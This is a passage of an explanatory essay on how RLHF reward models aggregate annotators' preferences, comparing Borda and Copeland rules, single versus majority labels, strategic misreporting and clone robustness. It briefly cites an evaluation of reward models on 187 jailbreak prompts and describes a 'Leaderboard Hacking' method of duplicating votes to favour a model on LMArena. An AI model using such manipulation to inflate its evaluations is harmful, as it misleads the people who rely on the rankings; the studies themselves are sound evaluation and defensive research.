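An identity explains where the utilities go. For each annotator, find the share of sampled responses that the annotator likes less than y, counting ties as half. This is y's percentile in that annotator's own distribution of utilities, and it is also the chance that the annotator prefers y to a randomly drawn rival. Averaging over annotators therefore gives the Borda score. If u_i(y) is the utility of y for annotator i, and F_i is the function that turns i's utilities into percentiles, then

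average utility of y = average over i of u_i(y)

Borda(y) = average over i of F_i(u_i(y))

For the six annotators who like A best, the percentiles are 0.83 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.17 for C. The 7-unit gap between A and B and the 1-unit gap between B and C both become a third.

Percentiles discard the scale of each person's utilities, so multiplying one annotator's utilities by 100 doesn't change that annotator's percentiles. They also compress the extremes if a person's utilities follow a bell curve. Moving from the average to one standard deviation above it raises a response from the 50th percentile to the 84th, a gain of 34 points, while moving from two deviations above to three raises it from the 98th to the 99.9th, a gain of about 2. If the utilities are instead evenly spread between the worst response and the best, the percentiles are the same utilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1, without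 compression.

### What comparisons can and cannot reveal about average utility

Borda's rule ranks responses by average utility if annotators' deviations from each response's average are independent across responses, all follow the same distribution, and can differ by small amounts in either direction. A response with a higher average then has a better chance against each rival than one with a lower average. Normal and uniform deviations both meet these conditions.

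This condition is close to treating disagreement as noise, where people make random errors of similar size about every response. The Pell Grant example violates the condition because utilities vary far more for the response that mentions the grant than for the one that doesn't.

Outside such cases, no other training method is guaranteed to recover average utility from comparisons either. Suppose everyone's utility for A is 0. In one population, the utility of B is 3 for half the annotators and −1 for the rest. In another, it is 1 for half and −3 for the rest. Annotators split evenly between A and B in both populations, so any method receives the same data. But B's average utility is 1 in the first population and −1 in the second, so a method that returns one fixed ranking must get at least one of them wrong. Halpern and colleagues note that the problem remains if annotators choose with Bradley–Terry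 probabilities instead of always picking the response they like better.

The theorem assumes that one person's utility can be compared with another's. Someone who thinks such comparisons are meaningless will not accept average utility as a goal, and so will not fault Borda's rule for failing to reach it. But it is hard to describe what goes wrong in the Pell Grant example without saying that poor students lose more than rich ones gain.

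Borda aggregation can fail to choose the option with the highest total utility even when people don't disagree. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, treat users' questions as the voters and a model's strategies for answering them as the candidates. In their example, a model cannot tell three questions apart and must use one strategy for all of them. Strategy A is best for two of the questions, B is best for the third, and C is second-best for all three. The Borda points are 4 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C. If the total utilities are 2 for A, 1 for B and 2.7 for C, A wins the Borda count even though C has the highest total utility.

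Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit that holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. For any starting model and training algorithm, there is some utility function for which the trained model falls short of the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This is a worst case, and it doesn't show how far typical training falls short. They expect the problem to be most serious for reasoning, where a careful strategy that often backtracks may look worse than a direct one on most questions but be far more useful on a few. They recommend that people give numerical scores as well as comparisons.

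### Whether strong preferences should count for more

Ignoring intensity also has advantages. Suppose, with the same numbers as in the Pell Grant example, that the 20% badly want the chatbot to endorse a conspiracy theory about vaccines, while the other 80% mildly dislike this. Average utility again rises by 3.2, so a developer who maximised it would train the chatbot to endorse the theory. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The calculations in the two cases are identical, so treating them differently requires a judgment that the students' need is legitimate and the conspiracy theorists' wish is not, which neither rule makes.

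Borda's rule rewards wide acceptance, so it ranks polarising responses lower, as Halpern and colleagues note. Critics reply that this rewards blandness. A compromise can still lose, however. In the example from Zhao and colleagues, the compromise, strategy C, lost to a strategy with two of the three first places.

According to *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), the welfare that Borda can lose is also bounded if annotators choose with Bradley–Terry probabilities, because their choices then carry some information about how strong their preferences are. People pick a response more consistently when they like it much more than the alternative.

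### Experiments with mixed labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data in which each response was a number a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, a response had utility a for every annotator. From 0.8 upwards, it had utility 2a for half of the annotators and 0 for the rest, so average utility was still a and was highest at a = 1. The Borda score is a + 0.1 below 0.8 and a/2 + 0.05 from there on, so it drops from 0.9 to 0.45 at a = 0.8 and rises only to 0.55 at a = 1. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda scores rather than average utility, which confirms the theorem in a setting that nearly meets its assumptions.

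The other experiment used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of comparisons in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. A reward model trained on all the comparisons is not given the annotator's objective. In the original data, the objective could often be inferred from the prompt, because the harmlessness annotators had mostly seen prompts that invited bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 used the original objective, its labels matched the human labels 63% of the time.

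They then trained reward models on top of the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 2. They tested the models on 187 jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each prompt came with one safe and one harmful response, and the jailbreak rate is how often the reward model scored the harmful one higher. They also measured how often each reward model agreed with people about which of two responses to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

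| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

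The last four rows use *distributional preference learning*, which predicts a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and its loss for one comparison is

−log Φ( (μ(preferred) − μ(rejected)) / √(σ(preferred)² + σ(rejected)²) )

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution. A response that divides annotators tends to win some comparisons and lose others whether the rival is good or bad, and a large σ fits that pattern. The categorical version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores instead.

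The cautious rows score each response by its 1% quantile, the value its predicted score has only a 1% chance of falling below. If a harmful response has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and a safe one has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, the harmful one wins on the mean, but the quantiles are −1.33 and 0.27, so the safe one wins. The method does not require knowing which objective an annotator had in mind. It also measures how much of the variation in scores comes from the responses themselves rather than from hidden context. In the mean-and-variance version, this share was 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together. The lower share for the combined labels suggests that the method detected the conflict between the two objectives.

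These 2023 results come from a small model and are weaker evidence about Borda's rule than the theorem is. Pooling two sets of labels should give a jailbreak rate somewhere between the two separate ones under almost any rule, and the researchers did not compare Borda's rule with another. They also partly created the hidden context themselves, since the original prompts had revealed much of it. The cautious categorical model preferred the harmful response on 25 of 187 prompts, compared with 47 for the standard model, a difference of 22 prompts. Without the cautious quantile, both distributional versions did worse than the standard model. The researchers tested only reward models and did not train a chatbot on any of them.

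In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024), Pitis, Xiao and colleagues object that predicting a range of scores leaves the context hidden. They propose stating the context, for example by telling the reward model that the reader is a doctor or that an essay must cite nutritional facts. A developer who has separate scores for each context can combine them by Borda's rule, average utility or another method.

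To test whether reward models can use such information, they had GPT-4 Turbo write over 20,000 examples in which one context favours the first response and another favours the second. Without the context, a seven-billion-parameter reward model picked the right response 51.0% of the time, about chance. With the context, it was right 86.7% of the time, and further training on such examples raised this to 98.5%. The researchers designed the examples so that the right choice was easy once the context was known, so real disagreements will be harder. They also found that a description of a user, inferred from 16 to 32 of that user's choices, helped predict further choices.

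Testing Borda's rule on real conflicts of value would require knowing who made each comparison. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers typically discard this information. Halpern and colleagues describe newer methods that group annotators, or learn a short numerical description of each user, and then fit a reward model to each group or user. These methods aim to serve different people separately, and do not measure what those people lose under a pooled reward model.

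### Annotators who misreport

Annotators who know the rule may have a reason to lie. In the running example, B wins with a Borda sum of 1.4 against 1.2 for A. Suppose that two of the three annotators who like A best claim to prefer C to B. B's share against C falls from 100% to 60%, and the sums become 1.2 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.8 for C, so A wins. If only one of them lies, A and B tie. The lie works because comparisons between B and C affect whether B ranks above A.

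Whether lying helps the liars depends on how hard the last stage of training pushes towards high scores. With β = 1 and a uniform starting model, the two lies raise A's probability only from 38% to 43%, but raise that of C, the liars' least favourite, from 11% to 25%. The liars gain only if the value they place on B is less than about a quarter of the way from C's to A's. With β = 5, A's probability rises from 18% to 76% and C's from almost nothing to 5%, so they gain unless they like B almost as much as A.

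An and Du suggest that Condorcet-consistent rules may be harder to manipulate than Borda's. Copeland's rule is harder to manipulate in this example, because A wins on honest ballots and the two annotators who dislike A cannot change that. But according to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any rule that chooses a single winner sometimes gives a voter a reason to lie, unless it always follows the same voter or always chooses between the same two candidates.

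Aiming at average utility has its own problem, because people can exaggerate their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines a method that fits a reward to each annotator separately and maximises the sum. In its example, one annotator cares only about one quality, such as brevity, and another only about a second, such as warmth. Response P has half a unit of each quality, while Q has three quarters of a unit of brevity and no warmth. With honest answers, P wins with a total of 1 against 0.75. If the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, P's reported total falls to 0.5 and Q wins. The first annotator's utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the true total falls from 1 to 0.75.

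Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic annotator can make this method's result almost arbitrarily bad. They also prove that, with k annotators, any training method that never rewards lying achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. Their compromise takes the median of the annotators' fitted weights for each quality, then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable estimate of those medians. An annotator whose weight is above the median cannot move the median by exaggerating upwards. Under their assumptions, the possible gain from lying shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons per annotator. Their method requires linear rewards, knowledge of who made each comparison, and a policy that can adjust every quality independently.

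*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* reaches a more reassuring result for annotators who hold firm views and can change only which response they pick, not how consistently they pick it. In that limit, RLHF in the paper's model approaches a rule that decides each issue by a separate vote, and annotators gain nothing by lying. The lie in the running example depends on a link between comparisons that such a rule lacks.

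Other proposals use payments. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) applies a classic scheme from economics that sets payments so that it is in each participant's interest to be honest. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. According to *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), even methods that learn how much to trust each worker generally assume that workers are honest.

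A manipulator may not need false answers. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) studies LMArena, a public website that ranks chatbots by users' votes. The attacker finds the language in which a chosen model ranks highest and adds up to 10,000 copies of existing votes in that language, about 10% of the total. Each added vote repeats a real user's judgment, but the mix of questions now favours the chosen model. If developers reuse the same prompts to evaluate later models, those evaluations will also favour similar models.

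### What richer questions recover

Pooled comparisons are enough to compute some voting rules but not others. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda's and Copeland's rules depend only on the share of annotators who prefer each response to each other one. A developer could therefore train a model to predict these shares and choose between the two rules afterwards. But among rules that give points for each position on a ballot, only Borda's, up to a change of scale, can be computed from these shares. Suppose two annotators rank the responses A, B, C and C, B, A, and another two rank them B, A, C and C, A, B. Each pair of responses splits both groups evenly. But if the developer asks for the best of all three, the first group picks A and C, while the second picks B and C.

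According to Halpern and colleagues, Cherapanamjeri and others proved that best-of-three questions recover essentially all of a population's preferences under suitable conditions, while pairwise questions don't.

Another option is to ask each person two questions. Ge and colleagues describe each response by a list of numerical features and each annotator by a list of weights on those features, so a person's utility is the weighted sum. They also assume that all the weight vectors have the same magnitude, which means that nobody cares more overall than anyone else, and that the developer can find a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction.

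Under these assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. The developer asks each person about a random direction. For any one annotator, the average of (answer × direction) over these directions, where the answer is 1 for yes and 0 for no, points along that annotator's weights, and its length is the same for everyone. Averaging over the population therefore gives a fixed multiple of the average weights, which determine the average utility of every response. This is consistent with the earlier impossibility result because the equal-length assumption rules out the populations used to prove it.

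One comparison per person still cannot show how far people disagree. If half of the annotators have one list of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite list, every question splits them evenly, whatever the list is. Distributional preference learning has the same limit, because it predicts an even split between two responses with equal means, whatever their standard deviations. A developer who wanted to avoid divisive responses could not identify them. This matters for any goal besides average utility. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but the product of utilities for one person from each half, a measure that penalises inequality, is 4 for the first response and 3 for the second.

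With two comparisons from each person, the developer can see whether the people who said yes to one question also said yes to the other. Ge and colleagues prove that this is enough to recover the whole distribution of weights. In their model, a single question asking whether the annotator *strongly* prefers a response is also enough, for almost any threshold of "strongly", if the developer can control both the size and the direction of the difference between the two responses. These results assume unlimited data. With a finite number of annotators, the estimates are less precise, and recovering fine detail takes more annotators if each answers only two questions than if each answers more.

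Each contractor already makes many comparisons, so recording which answers came from the same person may cost less than asking new questions. Halpern and colleagues also mention response times, which can carry information about how strongly someone prefers an answer.

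## Training on one label per pair, or on majority votes

The Borda theorem starts from P(y, z), the share of annotators who prefer one response to another. Developers seldom know that share, because they usually pay one person to compare each pair. The dataset then records a 1 or a 0 instead of a share such as 60% or 90%. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that using one label per pair changes the voting rule. They ask why RLHF works so well when Borda's rule fails majority, pairwise-majority and Condorcet consistency, and answer that with one label per pair, RLHF no longer fails the last two.

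### Why Borda and Copeland coincide on single labels

Xiao and colleagues assume that, for a given prompt, exactly one annotator labels each pair of responses. Different annotators may label different pairs, and the labels may form a cycle. Let w(y) be the number of rivals that y beats in these labels. Every share is 0 or 1, so y's shares add up to w(y), which is its Borda sum. Each pair's only label is also its majority vote, so w(y) is y's Copeland score too, and Borda and Copeland rank the responses in the same order.

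A Condorcet winner among n responses has n − 1 wins, and every other response has at least one loss, so the Condorcet winner ranks first. If the labels all agree with one ranking, the win counts fall from n − 1 to 0 in the order of that ranking. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training therefore satisfies Condorcet and pairwise-majority consistency on such data.

The proof has a gap in the cases the theorem is about. Xiao and colleagues set the slope of the loss to zero, which assumes that the loss has a finite optimum. By Ford's condition, no finite optimum exists if some response wins all its comparisons, as a Condorcet winner does here.

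The penalty on large scores described earlier keeps the scores finite. When every pair is labelled once, it also leaves them in Borda order, which here means ordered by number of wins.

Training that starts from equal scores and stops early gives the same order, as long as the steps are small. Whenever two scores are equal, the response with more wins rises faster, so the other can never overtake it.

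### What single labels inherit from the population

The guarantee applies to the labels in the dataset, but a developer presumably cares about the preferences of the annotators who might have supplied them. A Condorcet winner according to the labels may not be a Condorcet winner among those annotators.

Suppose the developer has one of the five annotators, drawn independently at random, label each pair in the running example. B always beats C because all five annotators prefer B to C. A beats B and C with probability 0.6 each, so there are four possible datasets.

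| A against B | A against C | Chance | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | A wins | 36% | A, B, C |
| A wins | C wins | 24% | three-way tie (a cycle) |
| B wins | A wins | 24% | B, A, C |
| B wins | C wins | 16% | B, C, A |

A is the Condorcet winner among the five annotators, but training ranks it first alone in only 36% of draws, compared with 40% for B. In the 24% of draws that form a cycle, B and C get equal scores although every annotator prefers B to C.

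Response y beats z in the sampled label with probability P(y, z), so its expected number of wins is the sum of P(y, z) over its rivals, which is its Borda sum in the population. These sums are 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. Training on one label per pair therefore follows Copeland's rule in each sample and Borda's rule on average.

Unanimity can also fail outright. If we add a fourth response, D, which every annotator ranks directly below A, then in about 6% of draws A and D both beat B while C beats both A and D. C then ranks above B, with two wins to one, even though all five annotators prefer B to C. Xiao and colleagues accept that single labels don't guarantee unanimity, and argue that no rule could guarantee it if one annotator's own labels may form a cycle. In this example no annotator has cyclic preferences, and the reversal comes from taking labels for different pairs from different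 annotators.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues took all the comparisons for a prompt from one contractor's ranking instead of drawing each label independently, so the labels couldn't form a cycle. They encouraged contractors to declare ties and later dropped the tied pairs. On the running example, this procedure returns A, B, C with probability 60% and B, C, A with probability 40%. Social choice theorists call such a rule random dictatorship, because one randomly chosen voter decides the outcome. The expected numbers of wins for A, B and C are still 1.2, 1.4 and 0.4, since the averaging argument holds without independent draws.

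### Many prompts bring Borda back

This analysis covers a single prompt whose scores the reward model can fit exactly. Real reward models share parameters across prompts, which lets labels from different annotators mix again.

For fixed scores, let d be the difference between r(y) and r(z). A random annotator's label on the pair contributes, on average,

−P(y, z) · log σ(d) − (1 − P(y, z)) · log σ(−d)

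to the loss, which is the term the population loss contains for that pair. One label per pair is therefore a noisy but unbiased sample of the loss that produces Borda's rule. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove the same identity for classification in general: drawing one annotator's label per example and training on the full spread of labels have the same expected objective. On CIFAR-10H, an image dataset with many people's labels for each picture, the two did equally well when the full spread was available. Their method draws a new label on every pass through the data, though, while a preference dataset usually fixes one label for good.

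The more prompts the reward model treats alike, the more labels it averages over. Suppose 100 prompts each have an A-type, a B-type and a C-type answer, and the reward model gives each type one score across all the prompts. If each pair of answers gets one independent label, B has more wins than A in about 96% of random draws of the labels. If one contractor ranks all three answers to each prompt, B has more wins in about 91% of draws. The pooled scores follow Borda's rule and so usually put B first, even though a majority of contractors put A first and A comes out on top in the labels for a majority of individual prompts.

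Training on the same dataset can implement different voting rules, depending on how the model fits the data. A reward model that memorised every prompt's labels would reproduce one sampled ranking per prompt, as Xiao and colleagues' theorem describes, while a model that generalises moves towards Borda. The theorem is a doubtful explanation of RLHF's success because it applies to a model that has memorised its labels, which developers try hard to prevent. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, trained their reward model for only one pass through the data because more passes quickly overfit it, and they processed all the comparisons from one ranking together for the same reason.

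Xiao and colleagues call the consistency "largely incidental", because developers collect only one label per pair to save money. They warn that developers who start collecting several labels per pair will lose the consistency unless they change the loss.

### Majority labels implement Copeland's rule

They instead take a vote on each pair before training. If more than half of the annotators prefer y to z, the dataset records one win for y and nothing for z. Every share is then 0 or 1 again, and the proof above applies with w(y) as the number of majority contests that y wins. Ranking by that number is Copeland's rule by definition, and Xiao and colleagues call the method Copeland RLHF.

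If every annotator gives a complete ranking, the result satisfies all four axioms introduced at the start. Unanimity holds because, if everyone prefers y to z, then in majority votes y beats z and every response that z beats, so y has at least one more win than z. These results assume that each response's score can be set independently, and only some of them hold for linear reward models.

In the running example, the majority labels are A over B, A over C and B over C, so A ranks first. As with any labels that form a ranking, no finite scores are optimal without a penalty. With the penalty used earlier, 0.05 times the sum of squared scores, A leads B by 1.76 and B leads C by the same amount. Starting from equal probabilities with β = 1, the policy produces A 83% of the time, B 14% and C 2%. Cutting the penalty to a tenth raises A's lead over B to 3.39 and its probability to 97%. The annotators'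 votes determine only the order here, while the size of the gaps depends on the developer's choice of penalty.

With majority labels, the order of the scores also stops depending on how often each response is sampled, as long as the majorities form a ranking. Under Borda's rule, B overtakes A once C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses. Under majority labels, A beats B and everything that B beats, so A scores higher however often each response is sampled. If the majorities form a cycle, the sampling frequencies matter again.

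Copeland's rule needs the majority of the whole population, but a dataset has the majority of only three or five people. If a developer draws a new panel of three from the running example's population for each comparison, A wins the panel's vote against B 64.8% of the time, and likewise against C. Over many such prompts, the expected sums are 1.296 for A and 1.352 for B, so B still comes first. Panels of five raise A's chance of winning each vote to 68.3%, and the sums become 1.365 and 1.317, which puts A first. A overtakes B when its chance of winning each vote passes two thirds. Majority labels from small panels thus implement something between Borda and Copeland.

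Majority voting requires many labels per pair when the population is closely divided. If 51% of the population prefers one response, a developer would need about 6,800 labels on that pair to have a 95% chance that the panel's vote matches the population's majority. Xiao and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it needs many more labellers and labels.

### How developers label in practice

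Xiao and colleagues treat one label per pair as the norm in training advanced models. But Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent deployments take the majority vote and treat dissenting votes as noise, which would make them Copeland systems. Leading companies disclose little about how they currently label data, so the evidence comes mostly from InstructGPT and public datasets, which include both practices.

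MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 pairs, has four annotations per pair, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from crowdworkers. Its official labels are majority votes. *ResponseRank* (2025) trains on one randomly chosen annotation per pair "to simulate typical RLHF data collection", then tests the reward model against the majority labels. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) required at least two opinions per pair and discarded most of one source dataset because most of its comparisons had only one annotator.

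Teams that build new datasets often collect several labels per pair and keep only the majority vote. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used 16 annotators to compare long research reports, with at least three people on each pair and a recommended 10 to 15 minutes per judgment. Annotators could not declare a tie, and the majority vote was meant to resolve any remaining ambiguity. Information about how strongly annotators prefer one response is often discarded too. Lambert notes that some early projects, including Anthropic's, collected preferences on an eight-point scale and reduced them to a binary signal before fitting the reward model.

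For Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) filtered and averaged ratings instead of taking a majority vote. They had three to five people rate each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero on the scale. They kept the three ratings closest to one another, excluded the pair if those three still differed by more than 2 points, and rounded the average to a whole number. Pairs that averaged to zero after rounding stayed in the published data but weren't used to train the reward models.

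After these steps, every pair used in training has three annotators who agree on which response is better, and they are a majority because each pair had at most five annotators. The three surviving ratings can favor different responses only if each is −1 or 1, because −2 and 1 already differ by 3. Any such mixture averages to plus or minus a third, which rounds to zero, so the pair is not used. If three people rate a pair 2 and two rate it −3, the dataset records a clear preference for the second response and omits the dissent. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement, a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and credit the filtering for part of it. They regard a large disagreement as a sign that a task was too subjective or that an annotator missed something.

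*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes training on the preference data of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which combines HelpSteer3, some user votes from the chatbot-comparison site Arena, and synthetic safety data. A panel decided each HelpSteer3 label, while each Arena vote is one user's choice, so the training set mixes the two kinds of label. The reward model is a language model that reasons about two responses, scores each and ranks them. Training compares every pair of sampled responses and combines the results into rewards, a procedure the Bradley–Terry theorems don't cover.

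Test sets also favor the majority. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists several benchmarks, including HelpSteer3, as decided by majority human voting. When annotators split 60 to 40 on a pair, such a benchmark counts a reward model as correct if it prefers the response the 60% chose, regardless of how confident the model is.

### What a majority label throws away

Majority voting turns a 51% preference and a 99% preference into the same label. With only two responses and unconstrained scores, Bradley–Terry training on all the annotations would separate the scores by 0.04 in the first case and 4.6 in the second. Training on majority labels gives both pairs the same gap, and its size is limited only by the regularization penalty or by when training stops.

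If disagreement is noise, this loss is small and the vote improves the labels, as it did when three contractors judged the same summaries for OpenAI. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines why people disagreed, using the individual annotations behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, an earlier Nvidia dataset. It counts a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged, including pairs that the published version of HelpSteer2 had left out for high disagreement.

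The researchers then read samples of these pairs and assigned causes, often several to one pair. Differences in length were a cause in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and ambiguous prompts in 20% and 22%. Errors in a response, the cause that best fits the view that disagreement is noise, were a cause in 14% and 24%. In 20% of the MultiPref cases, both responses were refusals but declined in different ways. These findings are better evidence of why annotators disagree than agreement rates are, although they rest on the researchers' reading of the responses and not on the annotators' own reasons. Three of the researchers labelled the same 50 examples from each dataset and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

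Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, using either majority labels or every annotation as a separate example. On new MultiPref pairs where nobody opposed the majority's choice, the Bradley–Terry model gave the response it scored higher an average win probability of 79% after training on majority labels and 67% after training on all annotations. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, the averages were 66% and 58%. Training on all annotations lowered the win probabilities for both kinds of pairs but did little to help distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones. A model trained to predict aggregated ratings from HelpSteer2 scored the two responses 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed and 1.34 points apart when some strongly preferred one response and some the other.

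The free-score theory predicts that training on all the labels should recover the 51% and the 99%, and on the training pairs it would. But these pairs were new, so the model had to predict from the text alone whether people would disagree, and one score per response can barely express that prediction. Two responses can have nearly equal scores because everyone finds them equally good or because half the annotators hate each one. Reward models that predicted a distribution of scores identified the divisive pairs better, by 0.16 on AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

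Vote shares are easy to keep in the training data when each pair has several annotations. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) converts the votes in MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 into fractions and, for MultiPref, counts a tie as half a vote for each side. Training on such fractions with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss recovers Borda's rule, which ranks B first in the running example. Rounding them to 0 or 1 before training gives Copeland's rule, which ranks A first.

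## Near-duplicate responses and reweighted training

Whether a developer trains on vote shares or on majority labels, annotators can only vote on the responses they are shown. A developer usually samples these from a language model, and Halpern and colleagues point out that such models put most of their probability on a few meanings and styles. The same answer therefore appears in many wordings. The number of paraphrases annotators see depends on the sampler and any filtering, and has little to do with what people want.

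### A copy that changes the winner

Suppose a new group of annotators compares responses A, B and D, and 60% prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to D, and 70% prefer B to D. The last column adds an exact copy of D and counts D against its copy as an even split.

| Response | against A | against B | against D | Borda sum | Borda sum with a copy of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 55% | 1.15 | 1.70 |
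| B | 40% | – | 70% | 1.10 | 1.80 |
| D | 45% | 30% | – | 0.75 | 1.25 |

Adding a copy of D moves the lead from A to B, though no annotator has changed their mind about either. The copy makes B's big win over D count twice, along with A's small one. With D's score fixed at 0, A's Bradley–Terry score falls from 0.55 to 0.46 and B's rises from 0.48 to 0.56. The last stage of training magnifies these small shifts. If β = 5 and the starting model produces A, B and D's text a third of the time each, the trained policy gives A 56% of the time and B 40% without the copy, and A 36% and B 60% with it.

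Majority labels would protect A here, but they don't help when the majorities form a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each response has one win under Copeland's rule. Adding a copy of C gives B a second win, which puts B first.

*Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) provides some evidence on how often this happens, using 2,581 sets of rankings from experiments on group deliberation. In each set, five people ranked four statements that a language model had written from their opinions. Social choice theorists call two candidates *clones* if every voter ranks them next to each other. At least two statements were clones in 36.5% of the sets, compared with 17.3% for rankings drawn at random. Deleting one of two clones should not change the winner, unless the deleted clone had won, in which case the other should win. Instant runoff and ranked pairs always passed this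 test, and Borda's rule passed it for 91% of pairs. When one of the five people did not rank the two statements next to each other, the pass rate was 71% for Borda's rule and 83% for ranked pairs.

### A robustness requirement for reward models

Nicolaus Tideman introduced the election version of this test in 1987, under the name *independence of clones*. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapted it to reward models. They treat each response as a point in space, for example its embedding, which is a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. Two responses are near-copies if their points are close together. A training method is robust if, when a near-copy of some response joins the list and the developer refits the reward model,

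- the near-copy and the original get nearly the same score, and
- every response already on the list keeps nearly the score it had.

More precisely, for any list and any tolerance δ, there must be a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one keeps all these differences below δ. This requirement applies only when the win shares in the data match those in the population. With few comparisons, adding a near-copy also adds new votes, which should change the scores.

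Ordinary Bradley–Terry training, with a penalty on large scores, satisfies the first condition if near-copies win about equally often against every rival, since their scores then come out about equal, but it fails the second. Procaccia and colleagues show this using an example much like the one above, in which the preferences of three groups of annotators form a cycle. A beats B in 64% of comparisons, B beats C in 64%, and C beats A in 55%. If a response's comparison with itself counts as half a win, the Borda sums are 1.59 for A, 1.50 for B and 1.41 for C. Adding a copy of C changes them to 2.04, 2.14 and 1.91, which puts B ahead of A.

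Exact copies are easy to handle because the developer can pool the comparisons of identical texts before training. But long answers rarely repeat word for word, and merging paraphrases requires a similarity threshold.

The requirement limits how far scores move but does not guarantee that the same response stays on top. Delemazure proved that no rule can guarantee this if it follows the majority whenever there are only two candidates and near-clones are defined as candidates that all but a few voters rank side by side. Suppose 100 voters rank X, Y, Z, another 100 rank Z, Y, X, and one ranks X, Z, Y. Everyone puts Y next to Z, and all but one put X next to Y. If X wins, then its near-clone Y should win once X drops out, but Z beats Y by one vote. Electing Y or Z leads to a similar contradiction. All the majorities are 101 to 100, so the fitted scores are nearly equal and a change of winner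 barely affects a policy trained on them. For language models, stable scores seem a more useful requirement than a stable winner.

### Weighting responses by the space around them

Procaccia and colleagues repair the loss by giving each response y a weight w(y). Imagine drawing points at random from the space of all possible responses and assigning each to the nearest response on the list. The weight w(y) is the share of points that y receives, with ties split evenly. A response in a crowded region gets a small weight, and an isolated one a large weight. The new loss is

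−Σ_y Σ_z w(y) · w(z) · P(y, z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) · Σ_y w(y) · r(y)²

Setting its slope with respect to r(y) to zero, and dividing by w(y), gives

Σ_z w(z) · P(y, z) = λ · r(y) + Σ_z w(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z))

The left side is y's weighted win rate, and the scores rank responses by it. This is the Borda theorem again, with w in place of the developer's sampling probabilities. Because the penalty has the same weights as the comparisons, w(y) cancels and the order holds for every λ, which an unweighted penalty would not guarantee.

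Suppose each response in the example with A, B and D starts with a third of the weight. After the copy of D is added, D and its copy have a sixth each. A's weighted win rate is 0.55 and B's is 0.533, as before, so A leads again. The fitted scores also return to 0.55 and 0.48.

The argument for near-copies is similar. Suppose the responses are points in a unit square, and the list contains three of its corners, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), with weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of (1,1) at (0.9, 1) changes the weights of the other two corners only to 0.34 and 0.24, and (1,1) and its near-copy together have weight 0.42. If annotators also treat these two responses almost alike, the equations for the scores barely change. A closer copy would change them less. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted loss meets both conditions if preferences change smoothly with distance.

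### The Paris experiment

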